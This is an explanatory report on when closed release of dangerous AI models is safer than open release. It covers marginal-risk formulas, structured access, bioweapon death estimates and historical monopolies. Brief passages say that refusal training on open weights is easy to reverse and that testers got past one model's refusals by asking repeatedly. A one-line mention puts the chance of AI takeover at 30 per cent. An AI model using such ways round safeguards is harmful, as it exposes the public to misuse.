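# Capability monopoly: when closed release of an AI model would be safer than open release

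## What are open release, closed release and a capability monopoly?

The developer of an AI model can let other people use it in two broad ways, open release and closed release. In an open release, the developer publishes the model as files that anyone can download, run and modify. In a closed release, the developer keeps the files and offers the model, to everyone or to chosen users, through a service it controls, such as a chat application. People usually argue for open release because it spreads benefits and power, and for closed release because it lets someone watch for misuse. Once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network with little human help, a more pressing question is whether keeping it closed protects anyone. That depends a good deal on what other people can already get.

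The main thing a developer publishes or keeps back is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Most developers who publish weights still hold back the training code and data, so "open-weight" describes their models better than "open source" does.

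### The range of release

Between the two poles lies a range of options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided it into six levels, from a model that no outsider can touch to one whose every component is public. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. For the question of misuse, five steps are enough:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
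|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Vetted access | Use the model through a service, once the developer has approved them | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Public service | Use the model through an application, or send it requests from their own software | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, alter and pass on the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
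| Weights, data and code | All of that, and study or repeat the training | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The most important distinction is between offering a model as a public service and letting people download its weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define open models as those with widely available weights and all others as closed. They admit that this split is reductive, but keep it because many of the risks people attribute to open models begin when the developer gives up exclusive control over how the model is used.

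*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, which also takes computing infrastructure and technical skill. Someone who downloads a very large model can't run it until they get the hardware. This slows an amateur more than a criminal group with money, which can rent the hardware from a cloud company.

The rest of this report refers often to five models from 2026. The American developer Anthropic announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and gave access only to selected organisations. "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," the company said at the launch, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated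 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes two successors released in June. Claude Fable 5 is a model of the same class for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and was released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

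Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found it close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In tests by the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks and GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen, though the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

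### What a developer keeps by closing a model

Suppose a customer of a closed service asks the model for help attacking a hospital's network. The developer can see the requests if it monitors use, and it can close the account. If a filter missed the requests, the developer can fix the filter for every user at once. If the problem is in the model itself, the developer can withdraw the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists much the same powers and observes that the developer loses all of them once the weights are released. If the same customer had downloaded the model, he would send the requests to his own machine, where the developer can't see them.

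Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a published model keeps refusing until somebody changes it, which is often easy to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training. The institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

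Kapoor and colleagues sum up the difference between open and closed models in five properties of the open kind:

- Access is broader, because restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Meta's experience with LLaMA 1 in March 2023 is their example.
- Users can customise the model far more freely, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of their own.
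- Users can run the model on local hardware, so that sensitive data never leaves the building.
- The developer cannot rescind access.
- The developer cannot, by default, monitor or moderate use.

A hospital may want an open model because it can adapt the model to its own records and keep those records in-house. But anyone can fine-tune an open model, and the same process that fits it to medical notes can also remove its refusals. Some monitoring is still possible after open release, since some people run open models through specialised hosting companies, and a developer could arrange for those companies to watch for abuse. The developer could not monitor models run on private machines.

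A developer cannot reverse an open release. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users. It does little to stop a determined user, because earlier downloads remain and people can pass them on directly. Keeping a harmless model closed is therefore a mistake the developer can correct later, unlike openly releasing a dangerous one.

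Between open and closed release is structured access, in which outsiders use a model without possessing it. The name and much of the theory come from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Discussion at the time focused on which research outputs to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information enables only the good ones. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users either could do nothing with the model or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot.

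His alternative starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, and can then apply two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting and usage limits. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the restrictions. The second kind matters because users can copy a good deal of a model's capability without stealing the file, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

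Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3 service. A stricter one is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. It began with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October, security teams could apply for one of three tiers of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

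The "gate" is everything that stands between a would-be user and a closed model's dangerous capability. It includes vetting, refusals, filters, monitoring and bans. It also includes the security of the weights, because a thief who copies them can use the model as if it had been released openly.

### Capability monopoly

Even a well-designed restriction on access to a tool can fail to protect anyone if the tool is easy to get elsewhere. Suppose only one hardware shop in town sells bolt cutters. Bicycle thefts are rising, so the owner locks the bolt cutters in a cabinet and asks every buyer for a name and a reason. This makes it harder for thieves to get them. Then a flea market opens across the road and sells bolt cutters cheaply, with no questions asked. Thieves can now buy them there, so the shop's restrictions delay only its honest customers.

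A developer has a capability monopoly when it alone can supply a given level of a given capability. A company can be far ahead of its rivals overall and still have no monopoly on the particular capability that worries people. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the only model in April 2026 that could build sophisticated exploits without help. That would give Anthropic a monopoly on that ability, but not on writing convincing scam emails, which many models could do.

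The word "alone" also sets a strict condition, because rivals' closed models, open models and skilled people with weaker tools all count against a monopoly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers had automated ways to find software flaws long before language models, including fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. A developer can therefore have a monopoly only on what its model adds to such tools.

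By this standard, monopolies may be rare even at the frontier. AISI reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured, both in April 2026. This suggests that a second developer was not far behind, though it doesn't establish that the two models were equally good at building exploits.

When several developers have a capability and all of them restrict access to it, they have a shared closed lead. This is a weaker position than a monopoly because someone who wants to misuse the capability can go to the developer with the weakest safeguards, and any developer can end the lead by releasing its model openly, however careful the others are.

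Both positions are temporary, and two measures of time help show when they end. Lead time is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open model reaching it. A head start is the period in which defenders can use a capability that attackers do not yet have. The head start can be much shorter than the lead time. Suppose a closed model reaches some level in January, its developer gives defenders access in March, and an open model catches up in June. The lead time is five months, and the head start is at most three. The head start is shorter still if attackers get past the access restrictions in April.

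### The three conditions

The claim to test is that closed release of a dangerous model is safer than open release when the capability monopoly is real and the controls on access are hard to bypass and politically stable.

A bypass-resistant gate lets through only a small share of the misuse that open release would allow. The standard is comparative, so a gate can meet it even if a few people get past. A politically stable gate has access rules that last as long as the danger does, whatever governments, customers, rivals and owners may want. The hardware shop would fail this second test if a new owner who needed sales stopped asking customers questions, even if the lock still worked. In response to the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. Perhaps they should, but the gate's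 stability would then depend on the politics behind those rules.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, but if one fails completely, meeting the others adds little safety. The claim does not imply that a closed model is harmless, or that a developer should publish the weights as soon as one condition weakens, since imperfect restrictions on access may still prevent more harm than none.

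### Marginal risk

The safety of a release is usually measured by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one way for policymakers to judge open-weight models. The framework comes from Kapoor and colleagues and has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

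They also assessed two cases themselves. Open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune the models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone. The added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low in early 2024, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for it.

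That second verdict is now less secure. In applying the framework, Kapoor and colleagues stated its two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Fasano and colleagues now judge that GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they add that defenders can use it too. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so its judgement of an open rival's dangers shouldn't settle the matter, but both assumptions now need supporting arguments.

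The added risk of an open release depends on what it is compared with. An analyst can compare it with the world as it stands or with a closed release of the same model, but choosing between open and closed release requires the second comparison. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version is intrinsically safer. Analysts need to examine how well its safeguards work. If they work badly, the closed release permits much of the same misuse, and opening the model adds less risk than it seems to.

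Bengio and colleagues stress that marginal risk has a weakness as a measure, because small increases accumulate. Suppose five developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent of its previous level. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but after the fifth release the risk is about 61 per cent higher than at the start. A sixth developer will then measure its own addition from that higher level.

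## When does keeping a model closed reduce harm?

Closing a model has drawbacks as well as benefits. Even strong access controls may not be worthwhile if a rival publishes an equal model next week. Weak controls may still be worth having if their drawbacks are small. A small calculation can illustrate how the three conditions trade off against each other. Its values are invented because nobody has measured most of these quantities, and a "unit" of harm can stand for lives, money or anything else the reader wants to count.

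### What goes into the comparison

Suppose a developer has just trained a model with a dangerous capability and must either publish the weights or keep them behind a gate.

Let h be the marginal risk of publishing the model, meaning the misuse harm it would add each month beyond what attackers could already cause with existing models and tools. If the developer keeps the model closed, a share b of that harm still happens, so closing the model prevents (1 − b)·h a month. If b is 0.2, for example, it prevents 80% of the harm.

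Let T be the expected number of months during which keeping the model closed still reduces this harm. Keeping it closed then prevents (1 − b)·h·T of misuse.

Keeping a model closed can also reduce later harm, if defenders use the protected months to fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Let D be the later harm that this head start averts, which is zero if defenders get early access but fix nothing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on release timing, centres on the same effect: giving the model to the defender first opens a protective gap, while giving it to both sides at once may leave the defender no better off.

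Closed release also causes two kinds of harm. It shuts out some legitimate users each month, such as a security team whose requests look like an attacker's, and e is the monthly harm from that. C is the harm from concentrated control, which lets one company, or a government that pressures it, decide who may use a powerful tool. The formula treats C as a single amount.

Closed release is then safer when

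(1 − b)·h·T + D > e·T + C

Both sides of the inequality count harm and benefit to everyone, whereas a company's accounts cover only its own gains and losses. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the same choice in more economic detail and points out that private and public interests can diverge in either direction. A closed service protects subscription revenue whether or not it protects the public, and an open release can win a company users and hurt its competitors while misuse harms other people. A developer's preference is therefore weak evidence about which side of the inequality is larger.

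### How long the protection lasts

The protected time can end in three ways: another developer openly releases an equally capable model, the weights leak, or the access rules break down and access becomes open. The monthly probabilities of these events are r, s and p, which we assume for now are constant.

In the simplest case, a single event would end the protection, and it has a chance k of happening in any month. T is the expected number of months until it happens. At least one month passes, and after it there is a chance 1 − k that the protection is intact, in which case the expected remaining time is again T. So T = 1 + (1 − k)·T, which gives T = 1/k. For the same reason, it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six.

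Since any of the three events is enough, k is roughly their sum, and

T = 1/(r + s + p)

Adding the chances slightly overcounts, because two events can fall in the same month. The formula is exact if the three are continuous rates, as Commey treats them. Each route to a substitute has its own constant rate, the rates add, and the average wait is one divided by their total.

If r is 1/6, s is 0.02 and p is 0.03, then T is about 4.6 months. The largest of the three chances, r, affects T the most. Perfect security, which would reduce the chance of a leak to zero, would raise T only to 5.1 months, while halving the monthly chance that rivals release an equal model would raise it to 7.5. A developer that expects an open rival soon therefore gains little protected time from better security, though security may still matter for other reasons.

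### A worked example

Suppose open release causes 10 units of misuse harm a month (h = 10), and a fifth of that harm would still occur if the model were closed (b = 0.2). Shutting out legitimate users causes 3 units of harm a month (e = 3), and concentrated control causes 5 units in total (C = 5). Assume also that defenders do nothing useful with their early access, so D = 0.

Closing the model prevents 0.8 × 10 × 4.6, or about 36.9, units of harm and adds 3 × 4.6 + 5, or about 18.8. Closed release is clearly safer here, even though the protection lasts less than five months and the head start has no value.

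If the gate is easy to get past and b is 0.8, closing the model prevents only 9.2 units of harm but still adds 18.8, so open release is safer. The break-even value of b is about 0.59, so with these numbers a gate can let through more than half of the misuse and still reduce harm overall.

The protected time also has a break-even value. With b back at 0.2, closing gains 8 units a month and loses 3, so it makes up the one-time loss of 5 in one month. In general, when D is zero, closing reduces harm only if the protected time exceeds C/((1 − b)·h − e).

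That expression makes sense only if its denominator is positive, and the quality of the gate matters most for meeting this condition. At b = 0.8, the gate prevents 2 units of misuse a month but legitimate users lose 3, so every extra month of monopoly makes closing worse. The table gives the net benefit of closing for three gates and three lengths of protection, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of misuse that gets past the gate | 1 month protected | 4.6 months | 12 months |
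|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 18.1 | 55 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 4.2 | 19 |
| 0.8 | −6 | −9.6 | −17 |

So a long lead multiplies whatever the gate achieves each month, good or bad.

### When several developers have the capability

In the example, r was a single number. In practice, it depends on the separate decisions of several developers, so one developer's restraint can have less effect than it seems to.

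Suppose eight other developers have the capability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of openly releasing it while it is still dangerous. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them releases it is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. For n developers that each have a chance q of releasing it, the formula is (1 − q)^n. So even if a ninth developer keeps its own model closed, there is about a 57 per cent chance that at least one of the others will release the capability.

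Restraint still has some value in this situation. If the ninth developer had published, the capability would certainly be open, and even if another developer publishes later, the time until then counts towards T. But if each of the other eight has only about a 2.3 per cent chance of releasing in any given month, the chance that at least one does is already 1/6, as in the worked example.

The result also depends heavily on whether the eight decide independently. If they all always made the same decision, because they faced the same law or the same scare, the chance of the capability staying closed would be 0.9 instead of 0.43. But one decision can also influence the others in favor of release, since the first open release gives the rest less reason to hold back.

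#### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes a better-known argument with the same algebra. It describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for the group, and each acts only if she thinks the action would do good, but each estimates its value with some random error. If the action is harmful, most members will see this and do nothing, but whoever overestimates its value the most will go ahead. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic member, whose estimate is likely to be too high.

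If m is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members acts is 1 − (1 − m)^N. For example, if the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each member has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, and the chance that at least one of four members acts is about 50 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb as one example. Probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

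In the curse, m is the chance of an honest mistake about something harmful, whereas q in the (1 − q)^n calculation is the chance of release for any reason, including profit, national strategy, a belief in openness, or a correct judgement that release would do good. The calculation therefore gives the odds that a capability stays closed but doesn't show whether it should, while the curse is a claim that well-meaning groups will do harmful things too often.

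As a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting. In a simulated case where estimation errors had a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting was an estimated value of 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, whereas a lone agent could act on any estimate above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people misunderstand the curse when they treat it as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents as such.

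Such humility could help a developer that underestimates the danger of publishing, but it wouldn't deter one that publishes weights to undercut a rival's prices. A country's laws could bind both kinds of developer, but only within that country. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national law can recreate the problem between nations, because the nation with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

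Bostrom and colleagues admit a difficulty for their argument for conformity, which is that many valuable things began with somebody who ignored the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority. Similarly, if AI developers keep models closed partly because closed models earn money, a lone release could correct a shared bias. Whether it would depends on the true size of h, and the number of developers who oppose release is poor evidence of that when they all have the same financial interest.

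### Where the calculation is too simple

#### The chances change, and they affect each other

A constant monthly chance of 1/6 implies that an open rival is as likely to appear in the first month as in the tenth, which is implausible if the rival still has to train a model. If the rival instead arrived exactly six months after the start, with the other two chances unchanged, the expected protected time would rise only modestly, from 4.6 months to about 5.2. The chance that protection ends within the first month would change much more, falling from almost one in five to about one in twenty. This early risk should matter more than the average to a defender who needs eight weeks to repair a system.

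The chances are also correlated. A public service gives rivals outputs to train on, so even a closed release can raise r through distillation. An open rival model gives customers a reason to demand looser access rules, which raises p. Commey lists the same weakness in his own model, which assumes that the routes to a substitute are independent and so rules out shocks that affect several routes at once.

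#### Closing a model delays some people more than others

The formula treats all misuse as one quantity, but attackers differ in what they can do when a model is closed. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, who are spread across many organisations, are a third group. Each group waits a different length of time for an adequate substitute.

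In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and defenders wait about 1.43. After one year, such an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of already having one, compared with 50 per cent for a defender. If the capability is equally useful to both, publishing the model at that point helps defenders more. Opportunists complicate this, because anyone with no other route to the capability gains the full benefit of open release.

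Commey says none of this makes release the better choice. He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of invented values. Publishing weights with default safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. Permanent control was best in only 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 per cent of those with the most. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8 per cent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and 32 per cent when he widened them. The shares are less informative than the pattern, which is that closing a model does most good against people who couldn't get the capability any other way.

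If an attacker already has an equally capable model, keeping this one closed does nothing to stop the attacker and may take a tool away from the victims. A developer that wants to close a model because of one hostile state should therefore first check what models that state already has.

#### A captured gate can be worse than an open one

Closed release has a worse possible outcome than the worst one in the formula, where the access rules collapse and everyone gains access. A government or an owner could take control of access, use the capability against its opponents, and withhold it from everyone who might defend against it. Open release would at least have given both sides the capability.

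To see how much this matters, suppose that p is now the chance of capture rather than collapse, and that a captured gate does g more units of harm a month than open release would, until an open rival or a leak ends its monopoly. With the values of the worked example, the expected time under a captured gate is about 0.74 months. Capture would cancel the net benefit of closing only if g were about 24, more than twice the monthly misuse from open release.

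If the monopoly is much stronger, with only a 1 in 60 chance each month that a rival releases an equal model, the protected time rises to 15 months and the net benefit, before counting capture, rises to 70 units. But the expected time under a captured gate also rises, to about 12 months, because a rival is unlikely to end the captor's control. Capture now cancels the benefit if g is only about 5.7. A stronger monopoly therefore makes closing more valuable when the gate is well controlled, but it also makes it more important who controls the gate.

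#### Harm may come in rare catastrophes

So far h has been a steady flow, which suits scams and ordinary break-ins. For biological weapons, h would be an average over very unlikely, very large events. Suppose that open release brings a 1 in 100 chance each month of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The average is still 10 units a month, so the formula gives the same answer. But over 4.6 months there is only about a 4.5 per cent chance of the disaster. More than 95 times out of 100, a developer that keeps the model closed will have accepted the drawbacks of closure without preventing a disaster, and will find it hard to show customers that the closure was worthwhile.

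Rare catastrophes also change what counts as a good gate. A filter that stops four dangerous requests in five may do little against one patient attacker who tries fifty wordings. The share b has to be a share of the harm. If the most persistent people cause most of the harm, b could be far higher than the share of requests that get through.

### An estimate in lives

Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives the best-known numerical estimate of this kind of harm. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote it soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimated that openly releasing models with this ability would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

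The average comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. He adds that a few widely reported attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States.

The number depends on his comparison of a world with such open models to one in which nobody has released any and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. In the formula's terms, the safeguards stop nearly all the misuse, and no rival's open release ends that protection. The 100,000 deaths are therefore the harm of moving from a world where the capability is well contained to one where it is freely available. One more open release in a world that already has several might cause almost no additional deaths.

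Dangerous capabilities may already have spread beyond closed models. According to Zhang, OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. If that level of knowledge helps amateurs significantly, open models could already provide that help. If it doesn't, the test is a poor guide to whether a model has reached Greenblatt's threshold.

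The only large laboratory trial among these sources points to the second reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among novices with internet access alone, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who could also use language models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. When forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

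This doesn't refute Greenblatt's estimate, which is conditional on models that do help. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on written questions has crossed the threshold. Developers have tended to be cautious given this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

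Greenblatt's figures also don't fully account for 100,000 deaths a year. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of 30 million deaths gives an average of 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000 from COVID-sized pandemics alone, the annual chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Worse pandemics or many imitators could account for the difference, but Greenblatt doesn't give numbers for them.

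Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a lower figure with a more explicit model. He considered only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. His model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would try, the share the authorities would fail to stop, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven outside reviewers gave a median of 8,000 for the same scenario.

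Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 extra deaths a year is still within Righetti's 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000, and Righetti's own estimate of 12,000 rises to 50,000 if AI also helps to discover new viruses. Greenblatt's figure gives a value for h of about 8,300 deaths a month, while Righetti's 12,000 gives 1,000. A developer weighing a costly gate could easily reach opposite conclusions from these two values, and the evidence can't yet exclude either.

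One commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that terrorists have always had cheap ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. Greenblatt agreed that the risk is substantially lower because there are few would-be bioterrorists. But he replied that his probability estimates are low enough to hold even if there are only a few slightly competent attempts.

Greenblatt does not conclude that people should campaign against such releases. He values the deaths alone at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year, and he doubts that open weights bring ordinary benefits on that scale. But he puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and he thinks open models reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths, though not by enough for him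 to advocate release. In the formula, the benefit would be part of e, the loss from shutting out legitimate users, and for Greenblatt it makes e large enough to reverse the answer. Another commenter doubted the benefit because safety researchers mostly worked with small models and had barely used the largest open ones. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit was uncertain and expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models.

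His estimate also depends on how well society screens orders for synthetic DNA, which an amateur would need to build a virus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers had to keep the leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The published figures don't separate the effect of closing the models from the effect of screening. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk from models at this first threshold, but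 not from later ones that help with frontier weapons research. Where screening works, it lowers h for both open and closed models, so a developer has less to gain from closing.

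## How long have earlier monopolies on dangerous capabilities lasted?

Governments and companies have tried before to keep dangerous capabilities to themselves, and their attempts show how quickly rivals catch up, secrets leak or rules give way. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In the 1990s it tried to control strong encryption, although other countries already had it. Its intelligence services reportedly kept one valuable Windows flaw secret for more than five years. OpenAI held back a language model for nine months.

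### The atomic bomb

The atomic monopoly ran from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a bomb-maker needed to find uranium, build an industry to turn it into bomb fuel, and design a weapon that could be delivered. Uranium looked like the strongest barrier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the first bombs), secretly controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. But uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Most people had thought it was rare because industry had little use for it and few had looked for it.

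The shortage still slowed the Soviet Union, as did its war-damaged industry. Stalin overcame both by sacrificing civilian needs, sending prospectors across Central Asia and seizing heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe. Soviet scientists had started on the physics during the war, and spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied details of the American work.

Secrecy failed first, because the bomb's design was stolen before the first bomb had even exploded. The American monopoly lasted four more years because a country with the stolen design still needed uranium and factories. The access rules also held, and in 1946 Congress even ended access for Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

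Most American forecasts of the monopoly's length were too long:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years late |
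| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years late, or 1 |

President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* recounts that CIA analysts repeated the estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953 three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. The CIA's director later argued that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is true only if the agency's forecast was the earliest possible date and not the most probable one.

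Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He didn't foresee how far Stalin would go to get the bomb, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying although he knew more about it than the other forecasters. An AI developer estimating its own lead could make the same mistake, because it knows how hard its model was to build and may know little about a rival's shortcuts.

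Forecasters also differed on whether having a bomb meant having a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. The length of the next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, similarly depends on the definition. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians as saying that the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came only nine months after the American one. But the Soviet device used a different and much less powerful design. The Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so by that standard the lead lasted three years.

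### Strong encryption

The British intelligence agency GCHQ had a monopoly on public-key encryption for about four years. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the public-key kind lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Intelligence agencies worry about strong encryption because it stops them from reading what they intercept. GCHQ's mathematicians worked out a practical method in 1973 and kept it secret. American academics found the same method independently and published it in 1977.

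By the 1990s anyone could learn strong encryption from a textbook. American law still treated it as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which are short enough that a well-equipped agency could try every possible key. The rules did not bind foreign suppliers, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The rules also failed to contain American software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad.

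In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of control, the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key that could unlock them with legal authorisation. Its encryption method was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the feature meant to guarantee the government's access. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the scheme, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the American government could listen to. Hardly anyone bought one, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits.

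The monopoly condition failed first here, because other countries already had the technology when the controls began. The controls lasted for years anyway. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" encryption keys left over from them, which exposed ordinary users to attack.

### Flaws that "nobody but us" can exploit

A zero-day is a software flaw for which the maker has not yet released a fix. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has kept some zero-days secret to use for spying. Its officials have defended this by arguing that "nobody but us" can exploit certain flaws, because only the NSA has the necessary mathematicians or computers, so leaving those flaws unfixed doesn't help other attackers.

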